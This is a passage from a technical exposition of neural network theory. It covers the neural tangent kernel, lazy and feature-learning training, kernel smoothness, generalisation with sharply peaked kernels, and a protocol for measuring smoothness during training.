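Attention thus makes the tokens within a text more similar, without a comparable effect between texts. The fully connected layers treat pairs of tokens from the same text and pairs from different texts alike. If these layers separate tokens just strongly enough to balance attention, the tokens within a text stay distinct, but the same separating effect can still make two similar texts diverge with depth.

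## Predicting how training changes smoothness

Training always changes a network's output, but how much it changes the hidden representations depends on how the parameters and learning rates scale with the width. In lazy training the representations barely move, so we can calculate the trained function from a fixed kernel. In feature learning they change substantially, and no fixed kernel describes the result.

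### The neural tangent kernel

Write $f_t(x)$ for the network's output after training for a time $t$, and $\theta$ for all its parameters. Gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error $\frac12\sum_i (f_t(x_i)-y_i)^2$ moves the parameters at the rate $-\sum_i (f_t(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i)$. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ then changes as

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

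The function $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how strongly a correction at one input changes the output at another. In a finite network, the NTK depends on every parameter, changes during training and varies between random draws, so Halverson remarks that it looks hopeless to work with. In the infinite-width limit, however, it is the same in every draw and stays constant during training if we write each weight as $\sigma_w/\sqrt N$ times a parameter of variance 1 and train that parameter.

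We can compute this limit alongside the covariance $K^l$. It starts from $\Theta^1 = K^1$, and each further layer gives

$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x') = K^{l+1}(x,x') + \Theta^l(x,x')\;\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z_1)\phi'(z_2)\big].$$

The first term comes from the weights and biases that feed layer $l+1$. The second comes from all earlier parameters, whose effect passes through the slopes $\phi'$ and one more random weight matrix. Once both inputs have the settled variance $q^*$, the factor $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'\phi']$ is the slope of the correlation map.

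For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases and first-layer variance 1, the factor is $1-\theta_l/\pi$, where $\theta_l$ is the angle between the two inputs' pre-activations at layer $l$. For identical inputs each layer adds 1, so $\Theta^L(x,x) = L$. For orthogonal inputs and three hidden layers ($L=4$), the recursion gives $\Theta^L(x,x') = 1.06$.

### The trained function

With a constant kernel, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their targets and $\Theta_{XX}$ the matrix of kernel values between them. Then

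$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big(1-e^{-\Theta_{XX}t}\big)\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

After long training, the exponential vanishes, and the trained function is the initial random function plus a kernel interpolation of the initial function's errors on the training set.

With a single training input, the correction at a new input is the initial error times $\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. In the earlier example with target 1, an orthogonal new input and three hidden layers, the Bayesian prediction was 0.605. Lazy training of all layers gives an average prediction of only $1.06/4 = 0.265$. Training only the last layer would replace $\Theta$ with the NNGP kernel and bring the average prediction back to 0.605.

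Lazy training barely changes the hidden layers. Each hidden pre-activation moves by order $1/\sqrt N$, or about 0.03 at width 1,000, and the output changes noticeably only because many of these small movements add up. Correlations between hidden representations shift by order $1/N$. The earlier results on how a small input change spreads through the hidden layers therefore still hold after training, and only the output's smoothness can change. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes such a model as learning by combining a fixed set of features.

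The trained function still contains the initial function. At an input whose NTK with every training input is close to zero, training barely changes the output. A deep chaotic erf network without biases therefore keeps its original sensitivity to small input changes at inputs far from the training set.

### How wide is wide enough?

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound how far a trained network with one hidden layer is from this limit. Over random initialisations, its output at a test input is approximately Gaussian, with a mean and variance that follow from the formula above. They prove that the quadratic Wasserstein distance between the output's distribution and this Gaussian is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$, where $N$ is the width, for training times that grow as any fixed power of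 $N$. They also trained 10,000 sigmoid networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, using a single training point. The measured distance fell roughly as a power law in the width.

The theorem requires a bounded activation function with a bounded and Lipschitz slope, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. It also bounds the error at only one test input at a time. The errors at two nearby inputs could be small but still larger than the difference between their outputs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the limit predicts smoothness correctly. The bound gets worse when the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta_{XX}$ is small, which happens when two training inputs are nearly identical.

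Depth also affects how much training changes the NTK, especially in the chaotic phase. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured the NTK of fully connected networks over 200 random draws per setting. In the ordered phase, the NTK was nearly the same in every draw and changed little during training at every depth they tried. In the chaotic phase, the NTK changed strongly during training, and its relative variance across draws grew exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio. Lazy theory is therefore least reliable for deep networks with a narrow correlation spike, unless they are much wider than they are deep.

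### A pointed peak at zero distance

The NNGP kernel of a ReLU network is rounded at zero distance, but its NTK comes to a point because it compares gradients. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights contains $\phi'$, which for ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron switches on. If two inputs are at angle $\theta$, a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the neurons in a layer are on for one input and off for the other, so the correlation between their gradients falls in proportion to $\theta$. The neuron values change continuously through zero, so their correlation falls only by order $\theta^2$.

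With $t = 1-c$, the first irregular term in the ReLU correlation map is the $t^{3/2}$ term found earlier. For the slopes, Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, derive

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z_1)\phi'(z_2)\big] = 1 - \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,t^{1/2}+\dots$$

Inserting both expansions into the recursion and dividing by $\Theta(x,x) = L$ gives, for small angles,

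$$\frac{\Theta^L(\theta)}{L} \approx 1 - \frac{(L-1)\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The table compares the decorrelation of the two kernels for critical ReLU with 20 layers after the first.

| Angle (radians) | Decorrelation, NNGP kernel | Decorrelation, NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.000048 | 0.031 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0032 |

If we change a single training image by 1%, or 0.01 radians, the initial function typically changes by 1% of its standard deviation. The correction from training falls by 3.1% of the initial error, whichever direction we move, so lazy training has made the output rougher around the training image.

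Unlike the roughness of the sign networks, this roughness doesn't compound from layer to layer, because the jumps enter only through the gradients. Adding layers makes the cone steeper, but Bietti and Bach prove that the exponent of $t$ stays at 1/2 at every depth.

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) extends the comparison to almost any activation function whose only irregularity is at zero. If the $s$-th derivative is the first to be discontinuous, the functions that the NTK can represent are one order less smooth than those that the NNGP kernel can represent. ReLU, leaky ReLU and SELU all have $s=1$. For tanh and GELU, both kernels are infinitely smooth, so their peaks are rounded.

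A kernel can have a narrow peak even when the activation is smooth. In the deep erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, the recursion implies that a small input change reduces the correlation about four times as much in the NTK as in the NNGP kernel, so the NTK's peak is about half as wide.

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) shows that the ReLU NTK's lower regularity allows functions of bounded norm to have arbitrarily steep slopes, but also lets it approximate rough targets better than a more regular kernel can. The difference hardly matters for easy image data. With 50,000 MNIST training images and two to five layers, Bietti and Bach obtained test accuracies of about 98.5% with the NTK and 98.6% with the NNGP kernel.

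### Does lazy training produce fractals?

Di Lillo and colleagues remark in their 2025 paper on fractal geometry that ReLU networks have fractal level sets in the lazy regime. They give no proof and refer to Di Lillo's doctoral thesis, which was then in preparation. Di Lillo's February 2026 CV still describes the doctorate as ongoing and lists no paper on the NTK.

The main steps of a proof already exist. Bietti and Bach's expansion implies that the ReLU NTK has regularity index $\beta = 1/2$ at any depth, and the 2025 paper's argument for rough kernels gives level sets of dimension $d - \beta$. A Gaussian random function with the ReLU NTK as its covariance should therefore have level sets of dimension $d - 1/2$, or 1.5 on the ordinary sphere ($d = 2$).

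The remark is plausible for the Gaussian random function but doesn't carry over to a network trained on a finite data set. By the formula above, the trained network's output is the initial function, which has a continuous slope, plus one multiple of the NTK for each training input. Each NTK term is smooth except at its training input and the point opposite. With finitely many training inputs, the trained function therefore has finitely many cone points, and its level sets are normally ordinary curves or surfaces.

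### Slow components first

The trained function also depends on when we stop. The factor $e^{-\Theta_{XX}t}$ shrinks the error along each eigenvector of $\Theta_{XX}$ at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a circle, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the rates are the kernel's Fourier coefficients. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, analyses this case for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Without biases, the coefficient at an even frequency $k$ is proportional to

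$$\frac{2k^2+6}{(k^2-1)^2} \ \text{ for the NTK}, \qquad \frac{4}{(k^2-1)^2} \ \text{ for the NNGP kernel}.$$

A wave with 20 oscillations around the circle takes 307 times as long to learn as one with two. If we train only the last layer, it takes about 17,700 times as long. The pointed peak that makes the NTK rougher thus also lets it learn fast variation sooner. (Odd frequencies above 1 have a coefficient of zero in this network, so it never learns them. Trained biases or another layer remove the restriction.)

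This order of learning, known as spectral bias, keeps the correction smooth early in training. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) found this useful when fitting networks to particle-scattering data. A few leading eigenvectors of the NTK were enough to reconstruct the target, and the noise in the data was in components that the network learned later.

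Spectral bias does not guarantee a smooth final function. A network trained to zero error has fitted the fast components as well. If two training images are 0.01 radians apart and have targets 1 and −1, any function that fits both must have an average slope of 200 per radian between them. Spectral bias also does not remove fast variation that the initial function had between training inputs.

### Scalings that let representations move

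To see what makes training lazy, take one hidden layer and leave the output scaling open:

$$f(x) = N^{-a}\sum_{j=1}^N v_j\,\phi\!\left(\frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the $v_j$ and the components of $w_j$ start with variance 1. The gradient for each $w_j$ is of order $N^{-a}$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves each hidden pre-activation by about $\eta N^{-a}$ and the output by about $\eta N^{1-2a}$. To change the output by a fixed amount at any width, we need $\eta$ of order $N^{2a-1}$, and the hidden pre-activations then move by about $N^{a-1}$.

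With $a = 1/2$, the NTK scaling, this movement is of order $1/\sqrt N$ and vanishes as $N$ grows. With $a = 1$, the mean-field scaling, the movement does not depend on width. The initial output is also of order $1/\sqrt N$ in this scaling, so the trained function no longer contains a random initial function.

In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu classified such scalings for deep networks and found that a well-behaved infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. Their maximal update parametrisation adjusts the output scale and the learning rate of each layer so that every hidden representation changes as much as it can without diverging. The hidden weights still start with variance proportional to $1/N$, so the results about random hidden layers also apply at the start of feature learning.

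### What one gradient step does

Now take one step in the mean-field network. The initial output is close to zero, so the error at each training input is just its target with the sign reversed. The step adds to $w_j$ a multiple of $v_j\sum_i y_i\,\phi'(\cdot)\,x_i$. If we replace the slopes $\phi'$ by their average, which is 1/2 for ReLU, every neuron's weights move along the same line:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j + s\,v_j\,\hat g, \qquad \hat g \propto \sum_i y_i x_i, \quad \|\hat g\| = 1,$$

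where $s$ grows with the learning rate. The direction $\hat g$ depends on the data, and for two classes with targets ±1 it points from one class towards the other. An input change $u$ now alters the pre-activations by a mean square of

$$\frac{\|u\|^2 + s^2(\hat g\cdot u)^2}{d}.$$

With $s = 3$, the layer stretches changes along $\hat g$ by $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ times as much as changes perpendicular to it. A random change to a 784-pixel image has only 1/784 of its squared length along $\hat g$, so the response grows by just 0.6%, and a test with random noise would miss the effect almost completely.

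The step also separates the classes further in the first layer. Suppose images in one class have a cosine of 0.5 with $\hat g$, images in the other have a cosine of −0.5, and the images are otherwise uncorrelated. Before the step, two images have a first-layer correlation of 0.25 if they share a class and −0.25 if they don't. After the step, these correlations are 0.77 and −0.77.

Random matrix theorists call the new weight matrix $W$, whose rows are the $w_j$, "spiked" because $W^\top W$ has an isolated eigenvalue. The term is unrelated to a correlation spike. With 1,000 neurons, 784 inputs and $s=3$, most eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ lie below about 3,600, while the one associated with $\hat g$ is near 10,900.

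### Smoother or rougher?

Feature learning can reduce sensitivity to changes that don't matter for the task by stretching a few directions and leaving the rest alone. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a theory in which the effective dimension of a network's gradients can fall between initialisation and the fitted model, which can't happen with a fixed kernel.

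Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that feature learning can also make the network's function less smooth. A network that learns features may rely on a small number of neurons. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along an entire hyperplane, so a few strong neurons produce a few sharp bends. A lazily trained network spreads the change from training over a huge number of random neurons, whose tiny bends average out everywhere except at the training inputs.

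Evidence for the argument comes from regression of random functions on a sphere, where lazy training generalised better, and from fully connected networks on image benchmarks, where the learned features were sparser and the predictors less smooth. Sparse features help when the target varies along only a few directions, but they hurt when it is smooth or constant along directions in which the sparse neurons' outputs vary, as with small deformations of an image.

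Some tasks require a rough function. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) studies a sawtooth function composed with itself $L$ times, whose number of oscillations grows exponentially with $L$. Regression with the NTK needs at least on the order of $4^L$ samples, about a million for $L=10$, because the kernel favours smooth functions. The best possible method for deep ReLU networks needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially in $L$, but this result does not establish whether gradient descent would find that solution.

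Theory therefore doesn't fix the sign of the change under feature learning. It depends on the target, the architecture and the measure of smoothness.

### Predictions that measurements can check

Several of these predictions are specific enough to test on ordinary networks.

- Compare the correlations between hidden representations before and after training at two widths. Under the NTK scaling, doubling the width should roughly halve the change. Under the mean-field scaling, the change should stay about the same.
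- Train a wide network lazily and plot $f_t - f_0$ against the angle from an isolated training input. It should fall in proportion to the angle for ReLU and to its square for tanh. The ReLU prediction fails below about $\pi/N$ radians, or 0.003 at width 1,000, because such a small change switches hardly any neurons.
- Train on a circle of inputs and track the error at each frequency. In the lazy regime, the decay rates should match the kernel's Fourier coefficients.
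- Perturb inputs along $\hat g$ and in random directions. Early feature learning should raise the response to the first kind of change much more than to the second.
- Count how many distinct directions the incoming weights of the influential neurons have. If Petrini and colleagues' explanation is right, networks in which this number falls most should lose the most smoothness on targets that don't favour sparse features.

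A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its level sets consist of flat pieces, and no measurement on the network can directly confirm a fractal level set. At most, the measured length of a boundary would keep growing as the grid gets finer, until the grid spacing reaches the size of those pieces.

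## Judging whether a network with a sharply peaked kernel will generalise

A trained network generalises if it predicts well on inputs outside its training set. Kernel prediction relies mostly on the training inputs that are most correlated with the new one. In a deep chaotic network, a new input has almost the same low correlation with every training input, so the kernel may give no information about which ones matter.

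### One constant level

In the extreme case, the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and a constant $c$ for any two different inputs. Take $c = 0.25$ and three training inputs with targets 1, 1 and −1. Solving the linear equations gives coefficients of 1.11, 1.11 and −1.56. The prediction at the first training input is $1.11 + 0.25\,(1.11 - 1.56) = 1$, which matches its target, and the predictions at the other two also match theirs. Any other targets could be fitted exactly too, because the kernel matrix is invertible.

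At a new input all three kernel values are 0.25, so the prediction is $0.25\,(1.11 + 1.11 - 1.56) = 0.17$. This holds for every new input, even one almost identical to the third training input, whose target is −1. With $n$ training inputs, the prediction is

$$\frac{c\,\sum_i y_i}{1+(n-1)\,c}.$$

If the targets are ±1, the sign of the prediction is the majority label. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) proves that very wide networks classify by majority vote if their NTK approaches this form, with $c > 0$, as depth increases.

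### Condition number and mean prediction

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how the NTK approaches such limits in each phase. They track the condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by the smallest, and the mean prediction, which is the output at a new input after long training, averaged over initialisations. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so the number of steps needed to reduce the slowest component of the error is proportional to the condition number.

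In the chaotic phase, the recursion for identical inputs multiplies the NTK by $\chi_1 > 1$ at each layer, so the NTK grows as $\chi_1^L$. For different inputs, the multiplier approaches $f'(c^*) < 1$, the slope of the correlation map at the limiting correlation $c^*$, so the NTK stays bounded. The rescaled kernel matrix therefore approaches the identity. The table gives the limits for $n$ training inputs whose targets average to zero.

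| Phase | NTK for different inputs, relative to identical ones | Condition number | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1 | grows at least as $\chi_1^{-L}/L$ | tends to a limit that depends on the data |
| Critical, smooth activation | 1/3 | $(n+2)/2$ | falls as $1/L$ |
| Critical ReLU | 1/4 | $(n+3)/3$ | falls as $1/L$ |
| Chaotic | 0 | 1 | falls as $L\,(f'(c^*)/\chi_1)^L$ |

An ordered network with $\chi_1 = 0.8$ becomes very slow to train as it gets deeper, because going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies the condition number by about 35,000. But the differences between kernel values shrink by a common factor, which cancels in the prediction formula, so an ordered network that does train can still generalise.

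The chaotic erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ has the opposite problem. With 20 layers after the first, correcting an error of 1 at a single training input changes the output at an input 60° away by only 0.00003. Training can therefore correct each output almost independently, which makes fitting easy, but a new input receives almost no correction, so its output stays close to its random initial value. Xiao and colleagues say such networks behave "like hash functions", which computers use to give each stored item its own label. Even similar items get unrelated labels.

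Xiao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks that flatten their last layer. They trained one network for each of 400 combinations of depth and weight variance, using 1,000 images and a learning rate of one tenth of the theoretical maximum. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance for ten categories. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but generalisation was better. They also computed the exact infinite-width predictions from 8,000 training images, for 1,000 combinations of depth and weight variance at each of nine bias variances. The depth at which test accuracy collapsed followed the theory across this range.

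The explanation assumes lazy training, and Xiao and colleagues say that it doesn't directly apply outside that regime.

### What survives of the trainability hypothesis

Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesised that networks are trainable only up to a depth of about $6\xi_c$. This still holds in the ordered phase, where the condition number diverges over the same depth scale.

In the chaotic phase, depth limits generalisation rather than training. The relevant scale is

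$$\xi_* = -\frac{1}{\ln\big(f'(c^*)/\chi_1\big)},$$

which is shorter than $\xi_c$. For the erf network, $\xi_*$ is 1.7 layers and $\xi_c$ is 6.0. Bayesian prediction with the NNGP kernel still follows $\xi_c$, so it can generalise at greater depths than lazy training.

Many of the earlier deep chaotic networks probably failed to train because their learning rates were too large. The largest usable learning rate falls as $\chi_1^{-L}$, by a factor of about 5,000 over 20 layers of the erf network, and Schoenholz and colleagues tried only a few learning rates. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment in which deep tanh networks trained after correlations had reached their limit, but did not generalise.

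Pooling changes these results by a constant factor. Averaging over $P$ positions divides the gap between the NTK's values for identical and different inputs by $P$. In the chaotic phase, this multiplies the mean prediction by $P$ and lets networks generalise at somewhat greater depths. In the ordered phase, it multiplies the condition number by $P$, and flattening beat pooling by a large margin over a band of depths in the infinite-width CIFAR-10 predictions.

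### Letting depth grow with the data

If the kernel becomes constant at infinite depth, a network might avoid this by getting deeper only as its data set grows. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) prove that, for ReLU networks of depth $L$, the ratio of the NTK for different inputs to the NTK for identical ones approaches 1/4 with an error of order $1/L$. For two inputs at a small angle, this happens only once $L$ is much larger than the inverse of the angle. With more data, a new input is likely to have a closer training input, so a deeper network can still distinguish nearby training inputs from distant ones. They also show that predictions keep depending on the input if depth grows no faster than this inverse angle allows, and that stopping training early keeps the predictions stable.

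The result permits little depth in high dimensions. St-Arnaud and colleagues consider about a billion random inputs with 128 components each. Even the closest pair is so far apart that the depth scale in their condition is only about 1.4 layers, times an unspecified constant. Real images are less spread out, which should allow more depth. But a prediction that depends on the input can still be wrong, and the theorem doesn't bound the test error.

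### A spike on top of a smooth kernel

A narrow peak does not always ruin predictions. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, add one to a smooth kernel $\tilde k$:

$$k(x,x') = \tilde k(x,x') + \rho\,\check k_\gamma(x,x'),$$

where the second kernel is 1 at zero distance and nearly zero beyond a small distance $\gamma$. If the training inputs are further apart than $\gamma$, the spike adds $\rho$ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. For a new input outside every spike, the prediction is

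$$\tilde k(x,X)\,\big(\tilde K + \rho I\big)^{-1} y.$$

This is the earlier formula for noisy targets, with $\rho$ in place of the noise variance. The function therefore makes the same predictions as a method that allows for noise, except very close to the training inputs, where it jumps to the exact targets.

In one example, the true value is 1 everywhere, but training inputs at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 have targets 1, −1 and 1, so the −1 is noise. A squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 fits all three targets but predicts 4.65 at position 1.5. With a very narrow spike of height 1 added, the kernel still fits all three, but it predicts 0.20 just beside the middle input and 0.23 at position 1.5. These predictions are too low because three points are little data, but the noisy target distorts the prediction at 1.5 much less than before.

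Haas and colleagues prove that this method is consistent, meaning that its test error approaches the smallest possible as the data set grows, even though it fits every noisy target. For this to hold, the spike's height must go to zero slowly, and its width must shrink faster than the distance between the closest training inputs. They also prove that kernels consisting only of a spike fail, because the predictions drop to zero between training inputs. With ordinary ReLU kernels in a fixed number of dimensions, if the training error falls below the noise level by a fixed fraction, the test error stays above the optimum however much data there is.

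Haas and colleagues built a spike into a network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) by adding a small, fast sine wave to ReLU, with amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100. The wave hardly changes the neuron values, but its slope reaches 1.4, and the NTK depends on slopes. For first-layer pre-activations of variance 1, it adds a peak about 0.01 radians wide to the NTK. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one fitted all the points and came close to the best possible test error. They tested this on only one small dataset, and other amplitudes and frequencies did worse. They say it is unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks and data.

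Dropout can produce a similar spike. Xiao and colleagues show that one dropout layer just before the output raises the NTK only for identical inputs, which keeps the condition number of an ordered network finite at any depth. But as depth grows, the smooth part of the kernel flattens while the spike keeps its height. At great depth, the kernel is again a spike over a constant level, so the network can fit its training data but can't generalise.

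### Infinitely deep classifiers that work

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found another exception, which has no separate smooth component. They study infinitely wide networks without biases and with zero-mean activation functions, in which correlations between different inputs vanish with depth. If the activation's average slope is not zero, the NTK for different inputs vanishes too, but after rescaling it approaches a fixed curve,

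$$\frac{R(\lVert x-x'\rVert)}{\lVert x-x'\rVert^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{2\ln f'(0)}{\ln\chi_1},$$

where $R$ is bounded and stays away from zero at small distances. This is the same power-law tail that the NNGP kernel has outside its spike. The predictions themselves go to zero, which makes the network useless for regression, but a classifier needs only the sign.

Whether the sign is right depends on $\alpha$. In $d$ dimensions, the number of training inputs at distance about $r$ grows as $r^d$, and each has weight $r^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha > d$, the closest few inputs dominate and the classifier copies their noise. If $\alpha < d$, the many distant inputs dominate. At $\alpha = d$, every distance scale contributes equally. As data accumulate, more scales close to the new input contribute, so the vote becomes local but still averages over many labels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues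 prove that the classifier is then consistent. For $d = 2$, the activation function $(x^3 + (\sqrt6-3)x)/\sqrt{12}$ gives the required $\alpha = 2$, because its correlation map, $(c + c^3)/2$, has slopes of 1/2 at zero and 2 at one. The erf network has $\alpha \approx 0.79$, which is too small in any dimension.

This seems to conflict with the 10% test accuracy of chaotic networks on CIFAR-10, but the conditions differ. Xiao and colleagues used bias variances from 0.2 to 1.8 for their infinite-width predictions, and biases make $c^*$ positive. The NTK then has a constant level that hides the tail unless the classes are exactly balanced. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also leave out the random initial function, which amounts to averaging infinitely many networks. In the erf example, the correction is 0.00003, while the initial output has a standard deviation of 1.6. Reducing this noise to the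 size of the correction would require averaging about three billion networks. Even with averaging, the test error of such classifiers falls only logarithmically with the amount of data.

| Kernel outside the spike | Prediction at a new input | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| positive constant | majority label | no |
| zero | zero | no |
| smooth, higher than the spike | as if allowing for noise | yes |
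| power law with $\alpha = d$ | local vote | yes, for classification |
| power law with $\alpha < d$ | close to the majority label | no |
| power law with $\alpha > d$ | close to the nearest label | no |

Whether a network with a sharply peaked kernel will generalise depends on the kernel's values outside the peak. These values must vary with the distance between inputs in a way that suits the target, and the variation must be large enough that the random initial function does not obscure its effect.

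### Which functions random networks prefer

Training has to change a network less if the functions it is likely to compute at random initialisation resemble the target. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied random ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. They prove that, for large $n$, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ bit flips away, which is about 5 flips for $n = 1000$. The number of random bit flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to $n$, and was about $n/3$ in simulations. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the corresponding numbers are 1 and 2 flips.

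The preference for simple functions depends on the kernel being broad. With 20 layers after the first, flipping one random bit out of 1,000 changes the class in about 2% of critical ReLU networks, but in about 40% of the chaotic erf networks. In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues likewise concluded from experiments on untrained networks that the preference depends on components such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation, and is not inherent to neural networks.

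"Simple" here means insensitive to small input changes, which is narrower than having a short description. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short description, but flipping any bit changes it. De Palma and colleagues' result implies that random ReLU networks almost never compute it.

### Weakening the preference

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this preference explains generalisation by weakening it and measuring the effect. They used tanh networks with 10 layers of 40 neurons and raised $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8, so the weight variance rose from 1 to 64. The networks classified all 128 strings of seven bits. They measured a function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv measure to the list of its 128 outputs, which gives low values for lists that compress well.

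In an initial sample of 100 million random networks per setting, all levels of complexity were about equally likely at $\sigma_w = 1$. The number of functions roughly doubles with each unit of complexity, so the probability of any single function must roughly halve with each unit. At $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most networks computed one.

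They then trained networks to fit 64 of the strings perfectly and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 initialisations per target function. On simple targets, the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks made significantly more test errors and typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks typically learned simpler ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance on any target. In a further test with 100 training strings, all 10,000 solutions at $\sigma_w = 8$ had a complexity of about 70 or more, while all those at $\sigma_w = 1$ had a complexity of about 70 or less.

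Larger initial weights also change how gradient descent behaves, so the difference in test error may not come from the initial preference. Mingard and colleagues address this with a Bayesian calculation that doesn't use gradient descent. They multiply the probability of each complexity level in random networks by an estimate of how likely functions at that level are to fit the training data. The result matches the main trends in what trained networks learned at both settings. The estimate uses only the five most accurate functions found at each level, so it is approximate and requires knowing the target.

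The problem is also tiny. Inputs have only seven bits, so even the closest two differ in one bit of seven and are not really close. At $\sigma_w = 8$ and with small biases, the correlation map reduces the correlation between even the most similar inputs to roughly 0.1 by the last layer. The kernel is then nearly constant for different inputs, so we would expect poor generalisation from the three-point example. A weight variance of 64 is also far above the values used in practice. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks with more parameters than data generalise at all from why one good network beats another, and their experiment addresses only the first question.

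## Measuring smoothness before and after training

Theory alone doesn't determine whether feature learning makes a network smoother or rougher, so we have to measure the effect. Many experiments suggest that training flattens a classifier's response within each class and concentrates change at the boundaries between classes. How well this interpretation fits depends on the measure of smoothness and the phase in which the network starts.

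### A measurement protocol

The following steps track how a small input change spreads through the layers as training proceeds.

1. Save the network at initialisation and after 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on. Some changes appear only after 10,000 steps.
2. Take 1,000 training inputs, 1,000 test inputs and 1,000 random vectors, and scale them all to the same length.
3. To each input, add a random vector that is perpendicular to it and has 1% of its length. This turns the input by 0.01 radians. Use the same changes at every checkpoint.
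4. At each layer, record the decorrelation $1-c$ between the two vectors of pre-activations, as well as their lengths. Do the same for pairs of unrelated inputs.
5. Compute the decorrelations that the covariance recursion predicts from the initial variances. Measure several untrained networks too, to see how much they vary at this width.
6. Compare every checkpoint with the prediction.

If training lowers the decorrelation by the same factor for the unrelated pairs and for the slightly altered inputs, it has made all representations more alike. If it lowers the decorrelation only for the altered inputs, the network has become flatter around its inputs.

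Training changes both the size of the weights and their arrangement. To separate the two effects, one can replace each trained weight matrix with a random Gaussian matrix of the same variance, do the same for the biases, and measure smoothness again. Any difference in smoothness between this network and the trained one comes from the arrangement of the weights.

### Choices that change the answer

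As in the earlier example of a single gradient step, random changes can miss a strong response that training has created along a few directions. Data-like changes, such as bending an image slightly or moving it towards an image of another class, are more likely to reveal it. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of change have the same length.

The choice of inputs matters because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. A network trained on images may behave quite differently on random vectors, which look nothing like images. The choice of layer also matters because training can stretch distances in one layer and shrink them in the next.

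Another choice is whether to divide by the scale of the output. Training often makes outputs larger, which affects the common measures differently. In the table, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $L$ is the depth.

| Measure | What it captures | Effect of doubling the output |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | angle between two representations | none |
| Trajectory length | length of the curve that a path of inputs becomes | doubles |
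| Jacobian norm | average response to tiny random changes | doubles |
| Linear regions | number of pieces on which a ReLU network is linear | none |
| Relative stability | response to smooth deformations, divided by response to noise | none |
| Magnification factor | growth in the volume of a small set of inputs | multiplied by $2^d$ |
| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | logarithm of the largest stretching factor, per layer | rises by $0.69/L$ |

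Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs, called logits, into class probabilities. With two classes, the slope of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the difference between the logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. As a network becomes more confident, its probabilities can therefore become about 250 times less sensitive to input changes, even if its logits change as much as before.

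### The baseline from the initial kernel

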